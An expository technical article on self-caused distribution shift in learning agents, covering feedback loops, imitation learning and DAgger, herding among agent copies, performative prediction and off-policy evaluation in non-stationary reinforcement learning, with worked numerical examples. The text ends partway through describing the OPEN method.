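# When an Agent's Own Actions Change Its Environment: Self-Caused Distribution Shift and How to Recognise It

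## What it means for an agent to change its own data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data an agent learned from and the data it now meets. An agent is software that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them with little supervision. Much of the standard theory of machine learning assumes that training examples and later examples come from one fixed source, so shift does not occur. In practice, the source changes for reasons that don't depend on the agent, such as changing seasons, worn sensors and new customer habits. The agent's own actions can also alter what it observes next, and shift that arises this way is called self-caused.

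Three cases show how an agent's actions can change its own data. An ad bidder has learned from last month's auctions that a click costs about a dollar. It doubles its bids to win more clicks, competing bidders adjust, and a click now costs $1.40. A sales agent with a list of 10,000 prospects writes first to those most likely to answer, so its reply rate starts at 8% and falls as fewer of those prospects remain. A seller has estimated from old records how much more it sells when it cuts its price by 5%. Its rivals kept their prices unchanged in those records, but this time they match the cut, so the seller doesn't get the extra sales.

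Each of these agents may have read its data correctly and made estimates that were accurate for the period they came from, but its next action changed the conditions those estimates described.

### States, policies and rewards

A distribution specifies which observations can occur and how often. For a system that predicts an outcome y from an input x, it is the joint probability P(x, y), the product of P(x) and P(y | x), and either factor can shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The inputs have changed, but the rule that links an image to its label has not. This is covariate shift. Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), the probability of each outcome for a given input.

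Both terms describe what changed without specifying the cause. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes how a news recommender could cause either kind of change. Inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away, which changes who the users are. A false story may also make the remaining readers more receptive to it, which changes what they will click.

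An agent that acts repeatedly needs a richer description. The usual one is the Markov decision process, which Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, write as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule p(s′ | s, a), a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ. The state is everything about the present situation that bears on what happens next. The agent takes action a in state s, the transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state s′, and the reward is the number the agent receives for that step. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes. Reinforcement learning is the search, by interaction, for a policy with a high expected return:

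G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

For the sales agent, the state includes which prospects remain, the action is the choice of whom to write to, and the reward might be 1 for a reply and 0 for silence. Under this description, the environment's rules stay the same as the list runs down, because the transition rule was always that a prospect leaves the list once contacted. The decline in replies looks like drift only to an agent whose state omits the list, such as one that tracks a single average reply rate. Khetarpal and colleagues point out that one can redescribe any environment with changing transitions or rewards as a fixed environment whose state the agent sees only in part. Whether the environment changed therefore depends partly on how we describe its state, which is a good reason to define self-caused shift by the data the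 agent meets and not by the environment's rules.

### A counterfactual definition

A distribution shift is self-caused if it would not have happened had the agent acted differently. It is an outside shift if it would have happened whatever the agent did. The test compares two histories, the actual one under policy π and another in which the agent followed some policy π′ from the same starting point, with everything beyond its influence left the same. (The theory of performative prediction expresses a similar dependence as a distribution map, a function from the deployed model to the data that result.)

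Krueger and colleagues use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean shift caused by an algorithm's own behaviour, as opposed to shift that would happen without the learner. For example, a crash-prediction system trained on summer data will encounter snowy roads in winter whether or not it influences any driver. They add that self-caused shift need not be bad. A working collision alarm makes its own predictions false by prompting the driver to brake, which is its purpose.

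Most real cases are mixtures. Suppose the sales agent's reply rate falls from 8% to 3% over December. Had it sent nothing that month, a message at the end of December would have drawn 6%, because people are on holiday. Then

3 − 8 = (6 − 8) + (3 − 6)

so two points of the fall are outside shift and three are self-caused. Now change the alternative. Had the agent sent half as many messages, the rate might have been 4.5%, and only 1.5 points would be due to the extra volume. Same log, different answer. A claim that an agent caused a shift is incomplete until somebody names the alternative behaviour, and doing nothing (the comparison in Krueger and colleagues' snow example) is only one candidate.

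The ride-hailing company Lyft is a large-scale case in which both an agent's actions and outside factors change its data. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, point out that each match between a driver and a rider moves the driver, which changes the matches possible next, while demand also varies by hour, by season and with events such as concerts. Zaichyk (2025), in *Learning under Distributional Drift*, models an environment whose next state depends on its current state, the learner's action and outside factors. A "drift budget" adds up an outside term and a policy-sensitive term at every step. Zaichyk also proves that some effects of drift on the next step's performance can be impossible to identify from past performance alone.

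Timing is weak evidence that an agent caused a change. If a seller cuts its prices on Sunday and its rivals cut theirs on Monday, the rivals may have already planned to do so. Finding the cause generally requires deliberately varying the agent's actions.

Much of the research on distribution shift leaves out shifts that the model itself causes. *WILDS* (2020), a standard collection of benchmarks for testing models under realistic shifts, covers only settings where the data do not depend on the model, and it lists feedback loops as outside its scope. A good *WILDS* score is therefore evidence of how a model handles external shifts, but only weak evidence of how an agent will handle a market that its own actions move.

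### Four mechanisms that leave similar logs

A log in which an agent's predictions get worse week by week fits several different histories.

The agent may have reached an unfamiliar part of an unchanged world. For example, a sales agent that learned from dentists' replies starts writing to law firms, and fewer of them answer. Law firms always answered at that rate, but the agent had never written to one. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, would not count this as distributional shift. Their taxonomy requires a change in one of the mechanisms that generate the interaction, such as the transition rule or the reward function, and treats thin coverage in the training data as a separate problem. The counterfactual definition does count it, because another policy would have kept the agent in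 situations it had learned from. This disagreement is only about what to call a shift, but whether the world has changed matters in practice, because if it hasn't, more data from the new region will fix the forecast.

An agent can also change its data by using something up. In the lead list example, the dentists who were keen to reply have already replied, so writing to dentists again will not bring back the 8% reply rate.

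Other parties may have responded, as the seller's rivals did, so here too an old action no longer has its old effect. Unlike an exhausted list, rivals have aims of their own, so they may undo their response if the seller retreats, or go further than the seller did.

Finally, the agent's actions may determine which data it sees. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) finds the same pattern in hiring, where an employer learns about the skills of the people it hired, and in predictive policing, where police record crime in the neighbourhoods they patrol. When a lender's approval rule changes, its records can shift even if every applicant is as creditworthy as before. The loop disappears if outcomes enter the data regardless of the decision, but this is impossible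 for a refused loan because there is no repayment to observe.

One system can show several of these at once. Pagan and colleagues also describe a lender that charges risky applicants more interest, which makes them more likely to default. The lender therefore changes the outcomes as well as filtering them.

A rough way to tell the mechanisms apart is to repeat an old action in an old situation. The old result comes back if the world has not changed, but usually does not after depletion or a reaction by rivals. Telling the mechanisms apart from an existing log is much harder, and Wibowo and colleagues leave open the problem of identifying an unknown source from interaction data.

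### Compounding errors in imitation learning

Imitation learning shows exactly how an agent ends up in unfamiliar states. The learner copies an expert from recorded demonstrations. In behaviour cloning, the simplest method, it learns to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. The training data contains only states the expert visited, but once the learner takes control, its own actions determine which states it visits.

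Suppose a learner imitating an expert errs with probability ε in states typical of the expert, and the task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the learner's expected total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε.

The square arises because one mistake can affect every later step. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε at each step while it stays on the expert's path. The probability that its first mistake falls on step t is at most ε. After that mistake it may be in a state no demonstrator visited, and in the worst case it incurs the maximum loss of 1 on that step and every later one, for T − t + 1 steps. Summing over t gives an expected total loss of at most εT(T + 1)/2. With 50 steps and an error rate of 1%, this bound is 12.75.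 If mistakes did not affect later states, the expected loss would be 0.5.

Ross and colleagues saw the effect in two video games. In a kart-racing game, a controller that learned from a human driver's laps did not improve with more laps, because most of them were alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the learner often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from well back, so no demonstration showed what to do when right up against one.

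Their remedy was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learned policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2.

Over successive rounds, the training set fills with states that the learner's own behaviour produces. After 15 rounds on the kart track, with one lap of data per round, the policy never fell off. A policy from an earlier iterative method still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

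DAgger guarantees an extra task loss of at most about uTε, which is linear in T, where ε is now the error rate of the best single policy on the states that the successive learners visited. The factor u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately. It is small when mistakes are repairable, but it can be as large as T when a single mistake ruins the rest of the task, which makes the bound quadratic in T again.

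Later theory showed that quadratic growth depends on the loss function, the expert and the class of policies. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. If the expert never randomises and applies the same rule at every step, and the learner's model can represent that rule, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert grows only linearly with T. Consulting the expert interactively then brings no improvement without further assumptions, though Foster and colleagues still expect interactive methods to have real advantages in practice.

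Researchers still use DAgger. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to repair software by mixing their turns with those of a stronger teacher. A model with 4 billion parameters solved 27.3% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 22.9% after plain imitation. They also measured how far the student model departed from the teacher in situations the student had created. Under plain imitation, this gap narrowed and then widened as training continued, while with the DAgger-style method it stayed nearly flat after the initial drop.

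A language model can also shift its own data by writing, since its past outputs become part of its next input. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum, a long but easy task, and edited the record of their earlier answers. The more errors they planted in that record, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Accuracy also declined with an error-free record, but by less, and they attribute that smaller decline to the length of the input. The experiment applies the counterfactual definition directly, since it varies only the agent's past behaviour. The effect was largely absent in models that reason at length before they answer.

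### Many copies, each with a negligible effect

Suppose a firm installs the same trading agent in 10,000 homes to sell power from each home's battery. (*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) discusses herding among similar household agents.) In past data, prices are high at six in the evening, so every copy sells then, and the price collapses. Did the agent cause the shift?

If one copy had held back, supply would have fallen by one part in 10,000 and the price would have collapsed anyway. By the definition, this copy met an outside shift. The same reasoning applies to each of the other 9,999, so under the definition no copy caused the collapse, although it would not have happened without them.

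*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) models the next price as a function of the current price, outside conditions and the weighted sum of all agents' trades. If N copies of an agent have equal weights of 1/N, and the price falls by b for each unit the average copy sells, then one copy selling one more unit lowers the price by b/N, while all N doing so lowers it by b. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) models the limiting case, a continuum of profit-seeking traders whose orders move the price only in combination. In that model, joining an existing herd can be profitable, and market stress is then more persistent than it would be with the herd alone.

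The definition still holds, but it has to specify whether "the agent" means one installation or the policy that all of them run. The firm chooses the policy, and a different choice would have changed all 10,000 copies at once, so the collapse is self-caused for the firm. A household can only switch off its own battery, so it is correct to treat the collapse as an outside shift.

Even a single copy can have a negligible effect on its own data while having a total effect on everyone else's that does not shrink as the market grows. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) separates the direct effect of changing one participant's treatment, which falls on that participant, from the indirect effect on everybody else. One copy's extra unit lowers the price by only b/N, but about N other sellers each receive that lower price. If each sells one unit, their combined loss is close to b however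 large N becomes.

Agents that different firms build on similar models are harder to classify, because no one makes decisions for all of them. How far they act as a single agent is an empirical question, and there is little evidence. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents that run on language models, reports a simulation in which similar prompts produced correlated behaviour, but also Federal Reserve experiments in which such agents herded less than human subjects. None of the studies it reviews measured market-level herding in live trading by agents.

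An experiment on a single copy cannot show whether the shared policy is causing the shift. If one battery sits out an evening, the price will still collapse, and its owner will conclude that selling at six makes no difference to the price. The owner is right about that one battery, but the price collapses because many batteries follow the same policy, and only a trial that changes many copies together would show this.

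## Performative prediction: stable models and optimal models

A firm that installs one trading policy in 10,000 homes wants to know how the evening price would respond to each policy it could choose. In the theory of performative prediction, the distribution map describes that response. A model is stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, and optimal if it has the lowest loss of all models when each is measured on the data it produces.

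### Forecasts that change what they predict

The idea is much older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an economic forecast published with enough authority would change people's behaviour and so make itself inaccurate. The sociologist Robert Merton's 1948 essay on the self-fulfilling prophecy described the opposite effect, in which depositors hear a false rumour that a bank is failing and withdraw their money, causing it to fail. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship estimated under one economic policy may not hold under another, because people adjust to the policy. Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, covers people who game a measure. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that predictions can change outcomes without anyone gaming them. For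 example, drivers who follow a navigation system onto an empty road will fill it.

Morgenstern thought this made economic forecasting impossible. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered in 1954 that a public forecast can still come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) retell the argument in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. Suppose the outcome is y = R(ŷ), where ŷ is the published forecast and both lie between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the line y = ŷ at some point, and a forecast published at that point comes true.

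### The distribution map

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. A model has parameters θ, and ℓ(z; θ) is its loss on a data point z. The distribution map D gives the distribution D(θ) that results when a developer deploys θ. A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the distribution that its own deployment produces:

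PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The model with the lowest performative risk is called performatively optimal. It is hard to find because θ appears twice in the formula, so changing θ alters both the fit to the data and the data themselves.

A model θ* is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces:

θ* minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over all θ, with z drawn from D(θ*)

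In this condition, the data distribution stays fixed at D(θ*) while θ varies. A developer who deploys a stable model, collects new data and retrains will get the same model back. Many developers respond to distribution shift by retraining on recent data. Perdomo and colleagues study an idealised version of this practice, in which each new model is the exact best fit to the distribution the previous model produced. If this process converges, the result is a stable model.

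The map never changes, so the same model always produces the same data. This assumption excludes shift from outside causes and lasting effects of earlier models. The framework also does not specify how long the data take to respond to a new model. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the response takes hours for traffic and possibly years for loan applicants.

Suppose a shop forecasts weekly sales of a product and gives it shelf space in proportion to the forecast θ, so that sales average 10 + εθ. Under squared-error loss, the best forecast is the mean of the data, so each retraining replaces θ with 10 + εθ. If ε = 0.5, retraining from 0 gives 10, 15, 17.5 and so on towards 20. A forecast of 20 produces average sales of 20, so it is stable.

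If ε = 1.2, the forecasts are 10, 22 and 36.4, and they keep growing. Each forecast is further than the last from the sales it causes: the error is 10 for the initial forecast of 0, then 12, then 14.4. Retraining more often would only make the forecasts and errors grow faster.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues give conditions that guarantee retraining converges. The loss must be γ-strongly convex in θ, meaning that for every data point it curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola (γ/2)θ². Any fixed distribution then has a single best model, and the slope of the expected loss is at least γ times the distance from that model.

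The loss also has to be β-smooth, meaning that its gradient with respect to θ changes by at most β when either a data point or θ moves by one unit.

The last condition is on the distribution map, which has to be ε-sensitive:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, also called the earth mover's distance. It is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If every week's sales rise by 3 units, the distance between the old and new distributions is 3. The condition therefore limits how far the data can move when the model changes a little.

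If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model θ*, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. After k rounds,

‖θₖ − θ*‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ ‖θ₀ − θ*‖

The proof compares two deployed models, θ and φ. Write G(θ) for the best model on the data that θ produces.

1. Replacing φ with θ moves the data by at most ε‖θ − φ‖.
2. By smoothness, the gradient of the expected loss at any given model then changes by at most εβ‖θ − φ‖.
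3. At G(φ) the gradient on φ's data is zero, so on θ's data it is at most εβ‖θ − φ‖. (A short extra step covers the case where G(φ) lies on the edge of the allowed range.)
4. By strong convexity, that same gradient is at least γ times the distance from G(φ) to G(θ), the best model on θ's data.

Hence ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖. When εβ/γ is below 1, each retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most that factor. G is then a contraction, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated retraining converges to a single fixed point.

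For the shop, squared error has γ = β = 2, so the threshold is ε = 1. With ε = 0.5, each retraining halves the distance to 20, from 20 to 10 to 5 to 2.5.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. Without strong convexity, it can fail even when the model has only a tiny influence on the data. For example, suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome is y = εθ. If θ is positive, y is positive too, and retraining minimises the loss by setting θ to −1. This makes y negative, so the next round sets θ to 1. Retraining then keeps alternating between −1 and 1, for every ε above zero.

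There may be no stable model if a small change in the model can cause a jump in the data distribution. Suppose a traffic app gives a road a congestion score between 0 and 1. If the score is at least 1/2, drivers avoid the road and it stays empty (outcome 0), while a lower score draws them in and jams it (outcome 1). Repeated retraining makes the score alternate between 1 and 0, and no score is stable because none is the best prediction of the traffic it causes. Under squared error, the optimal score is 1/2, even though the road is empty at that score. Such jumps arise wherever people act on a cutoff, for instance when doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds some level.

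### A coin whose bias follows the prediction

In the shop with ε = 0.5, the stable forecast of 20 is also the optimal one, because the forecast changes average sales but not their spread. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how stable and optimal models can differ. A feature x is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θx, and the true probability is 1/2 + μx + εθx, where εθ is the part of the bias that responds to the prediction.

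Write q = μ + εθ for the coin's total bias. The expected squared error is

PR(θ) = (q − θ)² + (1/4 − q²)

where (q − θ)² comes from predicting the wrong probability and 1/4 − q² is the variance of the coin itself. At a stable model the prediction is exactly right, so θ = μ + εθ and θ = μ/(1 − ε). Minimising the whole expression gives θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) instead. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the figures for x = 1 are:

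| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads | True chance after deployment | Error term | Coin's variance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best before any deployment | 0.1 | 60% | 62.5% | 0.0006 | 0.2344 | 0.2350 |
| Stable | 0.133 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0 | 0.2322 | 0.2322 |
| Optimal | 0.2 | 70% | 65% | 0.0025 | 0.2275 | 0.2300 |

The optimal model overstates the chance of heads by five percentage points. It has the lower loss because its overstatement makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

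A developer who starts at the optimum and retrains will see this overstatement in the data and correct it. The new model has θ = 0.15 and the next has θ = 0.1375. The loss climbs from 0.23 towards 0.2322, even though each retraining improves the fit to the latest data.

Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) examine this trade-off in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*. The prediction with the lowest performative risk is biased towards the extremes when outcomes move towards the prediction, and towards the middle when they move against it. If outcomes move towards the prediction strongly enough, the lowest-risk prediction is complete certainty about an outcome that remains uncertain. Low performative risk is therefore a poor guide to whether a model's probabilities are accurate. Whether an agent should benefit from steering people in this way is a separate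 question.

### What stability does not promise

Stable and optimal models cannot be arbitrarily far apart when the map is only weakly sensitive. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit that a data point moves, and is γ-strongly convex, Perdomo and colleagues prove that

‖θ_optimal − θ_stable‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ

For the coin, with θ limited to values that give valid probabilities, L = 1 and γ = 2. The bound is 0.25 and the actual distance is 0.067.

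The bound is looser when ε is larger. Suppose a coin is fair apart from the effect of the model's predictions, with μ = 0 and ε = 0.75, and θ can range from −1/2 to 1/2. The convergence theorem applies because ε is below 1, and each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so the model's predictions all approach 50%. But the performative risk is 1/4 − θ²/2, which is highest at θ = 0. Retraining therefore converges to the worst model available, with a loss of 0.25, while a model at either end of the range has a loss of 0.125.

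Nothing in the data from the stable model would reveal this. The coin lands heads half the time, as predicted, and any other prediction would have done worse on those same tosses. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. (Economists study a related problem in sellers whose false beliefs about demand agree with all of their own sales data.)

At the stable model, the original coin has a bias of 0.133, which fits μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25 as well as it fits μ = 0.133 and ε = 0. In the second case, predictions have no effect and the stable model is optimal. More tosses under the same model cannot distinguish the two cases, because they differ only in the bias the coin would have under another model.

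Refitting a model to the data it produces is enough to check whether it is stable. Checking whether it is optimal is harder because it requires some knowledge of the data that every other model would produce.

### Populations that remember

In many settings, people respond to past models as well as to the current one. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map, in which the next distribution depends on the previous distribution d and the deployed model:

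d′ = Tr(d; θ)

In this setting, a model and a distribution form a stable pair if deploying the model leaves the distribution unchanged and the model is the best one for that distribution.

Some kinds of memory only slow the approach to the stable point. Suppose that each week a fraction δ of the shop's customers adjusts to the new shelf space and the rest carry on as before. If the forecast θ stays fixed, sales still end up at 10 + εθ. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, each retraining removes a quarter of the remaining distance to 20, instead of half.

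Other kinds make the response stronger. Brown and colleagues give an example that, in the shop's terms, has average sales of

10 + ε × (last week's sales) + ε × (this week's forecast)

perhaps because buyers recommend the product to friends. With ε = 0.6, retraining gives 10, 22 and 36.4, exactly the runaway sequence that needed ε = 1.2 without memory. If the shop held its forecast fixed, sales would settle at 25 + 1.5θ, so the long-run effect of the forecast is 1.5 per unit, well above the direct effect of 0.6. The threshold for convergence drops from 1 to 1/2. Brown and colleagues' general condition is ε(1 + β/γ) < 1. A developer who measured only the immediate response could conclude that retraining was safe when it was not.

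They also simulated loan applicants in three equal groups, each a copy of a credit dataset with 18,357 people. One group reacted to the current classifier, one to the previous classifier and one to the classifier before that. The bank could retrain every round, or wait three rounds for all the groups to catch up. Waiting used fewer retrainings except when applicants could change their records very easily, but retraining every round always took less time. In one setting where the bank retrained every round, the quickest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions over the first ten rounds than the slowest, purely because it had newer information.

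Li and Wai (2021), in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, instead model memory in individual people. Each person's state follows a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends on the current state. The chain's long-run distribution is the D(θ) of the original framework.

Neither version helps much with the sales agent from earlier. A transition map can describe how its list of prospects changes, but under any policy that keeps writing to new people, the list settles at the same point, with nobody left to contact.

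### Mixtures of models

The convergence theorem does not guarantee convergence when responses are strong or discontinuous. A stable model still exists if the map is ε-sensitive for some ε, however large, the loss is continuous and convex, and the range of models is closed and bounded. But Anagnostides and colleagues showed in 2026 that finding one is PPAD-hard when εβ/γ is above 1 by a fixed margin. Nobody knows an efficient general method for PPAD-hard problems, such as computing a Nash equilibrium.

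In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid both obstacles by letting the developer randomise over a mixture, which is a set of models with a probability for each. The developer draws one model for each decision, and the data respond to the model drawn. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower expected loss on the data that the mixture produces.

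Farina and Perdomo's result concerns online algorithms, which update the model after each data point. An algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model on the same sequence of data. They prove that, for any distribution map, an equal mixture of the models the algorithm deploys over T rounds is stable to within its regret divided by T. This bound tends to zero if regret grows more slowly than T.

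The proof uses the fact that low-regret guarantees hold even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the next data point. A population that responds to the model is one such opponent, however it responds, so the average loss on the points that occurred is within Regret/T of the best single model's average loss on the same points. The losses on these points differ from their expected values only by chance, and those differences average to zero.

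In the traffic example, retraining on only the latest evening gives scores of 1, 0, 1, 0. Retraining on every evening so far gives scores of 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, which approach 1/2. About half the evenings are jammed and half are clear, so no fixed score would have done much better on them.

Randomising therefore gives stability no matter how strongly or abruptly people respond. The guarantee covers ordinary methods such as gradient descent, as well as several firms whose models affect one another's data. It also holds when the data depend on past models in any way, but then it applies to the sequence of models as a whole, since the data may never settle. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) obtains a similar guarantee for policies that change their environment.

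A stable mixture can still have a high loss. Suppose the shop has ε = 1.2 and its forecasts are limited to between 0 and 100. Gradient descent raises the forecast in every round, because sales always exceed it, and stops at 100. Average sales are then 130, so the forecast is off by 30, compared with 10 for a forecast of zero. The algorithm's regret is still low, because regret compares forecasts on the sales that the algorithm's own forecasts caused, and a forecast of zero would do badly on those sales. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that stable solutions can have the highest performative risk of any solution, and leave open what would make stable models optimal too.

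The basic result applies only when people respond to the model drawn for them, not when they learn the probabilities and react to the mixture as a whole. A bank that randomises may also score two identical applicants differently.

Reaching a stable mixture can also take too many deployments. For a convex loss, gradient descent is guaranteed to bring the mixture ten times closer to stable only with a hundred times as many deployments, and a large platform may manage only a few dozen a year. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduce the number to roughly d·log(1/τ), where d is the number of parameters and τ is the permitted gap from stability. After each deployment, their algorithm uses the average gradient of the loss to rule out part of the remaining range of models, and at the end it computes the mixture's weights offline.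 Each tenfold improvement takes a fixed number of extra deployments, proportional to d. This is practical for a scoring rule with twenty inputs, but not for a neural network with millions of parameters.

The same paper connects mixtures to the older theory by showing that if εβ/γ is at most 1, the developer can average the parameters of all the models in the algorithm's mixture and deploy the result as a single stable model. It also constructs a non-convex loss for which every mixture is at least 1/4 away from stability, which shows that the convexity assumption is hard to drop.

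### The map is unknown

A developer who wants to rely on the convergence theorem needs an upper limit on ε but has no obvious way to get one. Deploying two models lets the developer measure how far the data moved between them. Dividing that distance by the distance between the models gives only a lower limit on ε, because the response could be far stronger between models that nobody has tried. Brown and colleagues concede that an institution cannot clearly verify that a fixed transition map exists, let alone how sensitive it is. They suggest reading their theorems as conditional claims that retraining is sensible if the world does not respond too strongly.

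Experiments have done little to fill the gap. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a distribution map from real deployments. Researchers instead invent a map, or take a real dataset and add a mathematical rule for how people respond. The loan simulation above is an example. Such experiments can confirm that an algorithm works when people follow the rule, but they provide no evidence that real applicants follow it.

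The objection matters less for stability than for optimality. A developer can retrain and see whether the models settle, and the result on mixtures doesn't require a value for ε. But to find an optimal model, the developer has to know something about how the data change in response to the model.

Even a rough upper limit on ε can let a developer reject some models without deploying them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that calculates an untried model's loss on data already collected, then allows for the largest shift in the data that deploying the model could cause. Suppose a developer deploys the coin model with θ = 0, which has a loss of 0.25, and knows that ε is at most 0.25. On the resulting tosses, the model with θ = 0.5 would have a loss of 0.40. Deploying it could lower that figure by at most 0.125, to 0.275, which is still above 0.25, so the developer can reject it.

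The developer can also estimate the map. If they deploy θ = 0 and find a bias of 0.10, then deploy θ = 0.1 and find 0.125, dividing the change in bias by the change in θ gives ε = 0.25, and the formula gives the correct optimum of 0.2. This works only if nothing else changed between the two deployments. If the coin's own bias had risen by 0.01 in the meantime for an unrelated reason, the second measurement would be 0.135, the estimate of ε would be 0.35, and the developer would deploy θ = 0.333. That model's loss is 0.2322, which is worse than the 0.2285 that plain retraining would have reached without estimating ε.

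## Reinforcement learning when the policy changes the environment

In reinforcement learning, each decision an agent makes can change the conditions for later ones. Perdomo and colleagues noted that reinforcement learning can be seen as a case of performative prediction, with a policy in place of the model. The definitions of stability and optimality carry over, but some of the guarantees do not, because a policy can change both the states that actions lead to and the rewards they produce.

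### Passive, active and hybrid change

An environment is non-stationary if its transition rule or its rewards change over time. Khetarpal and colleagues classify such environments by what causes the change. Non-stationarity is passive if outside factors cause it, active if the agent's past actions do, and hybrid if both do. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) gives a hybrid example, a robot's motors, which corrode with age and also wear out faster when the robot uses them hard.

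Passive change produces outside shift, and active change produces self-caused shift. But self-caused shift can also occur in an environment that never changes, as when an imitation learner reaches states the expert never visited.

### A robot that wears out its motors

Chandak and colleagues describe a robot that does one task a day, either walking or running. Walking earns 8. Running finishes the task sooner and earns 10, but it wears the motors and so lowers the later returns to both walking and running. (This differs from rested decay, in which choosing an option lowers only that option's own reward.)

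Suppose each day of running lowers all later returns by 2%. The table compares a robot that always runs with one that always walks.

| Day | Runner's reward that day | What the runner would earn by walking that day | Runner's total | Walker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 8.00 | 10.0 | 8 |
| 12 | 8.01 | 6.41 | 107.6 | 96 |
| 24 | 6.28 | 5.03 | 192.1 | 192 |
| 25 | 6.16 | 4.93 | 198.3 | 200 |
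| 100 | 1.35 | 1.08 | 433.7 | 800 |

The walker has the higher total reward from day 25 onward. Whether walking is the better policy depends on how much the agent values later rewards. With a discount factor γ, always running returns 10/(1 − 0.98γ) and always walking returns 8/(1 − γ), so walking is better if γ is above about 0.926.

A learner that assumes all change is passive notices that returns fall by 2% a day and forecasts that both options will earn 2% less tomorrow. Running still earns a quarter more than walking, so the learner runs, and the motors wear further. As long as it keeps running, its forecasts for running are exactly right. A few days of walking would show that walking stops the decline, but the learner has no reason to try it, since it expects walking to earn less and have no effect on the decline.

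### Predicting a policy's future from another policy's log

To choose well, the robot needs to predict how well it would do under a policy it has not been following. Off-policy evaluation means estimating one policy's return from data that another policy collected. The usual methods assume a fixed environment, but OPEN, Chandak and colleagues' method, assumes only that the way the environment changes is fixed.

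The agent's life is a series of episodes, such as days, and J_i(π) is the expected return of policy π in episode i, whether or not the agent used π then. The assumption is that the distribution of J_{i+1}(π) depends only on J_i(π) and the policy the agent follows in episode i, by a rule that stays the same from episode to episode. For the robot, the rule is that the expected return from walking stays the same after a day of walking and falls by 2% after a day of running.

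Suppose a robot ran on a random 80% of days, and its owner wants to use the log to find out what would happen if it always walked. OPEN does this in four steps.

1. Estimate how the new policy would have done in each past episode. OPEN multiplies rewards by an importance ratio, which is the probability of the logged actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. The ratio is 1/0.2 = 5 for a day of walking and 0 for a day of running. With fresh motors, a walking day therefore counts as 40 and a running day as 0, which averages to the correct value of 8.
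2. Correct the change from one episode to the next. In the log, the return to walking falls by an average of 1.6% a day, but only because the robot ran on most days. OPEN multiplies the estimate for episode i + 1 by the importance ratio for episode i, so the only changes that count are those that followed a day of walking. The decline disappears.
3. Fit a rule that predicts each corrected estimate from the estimate for the episode before.
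4. Apply the rule repeatedly to forecast the new policy's return in future episodes.

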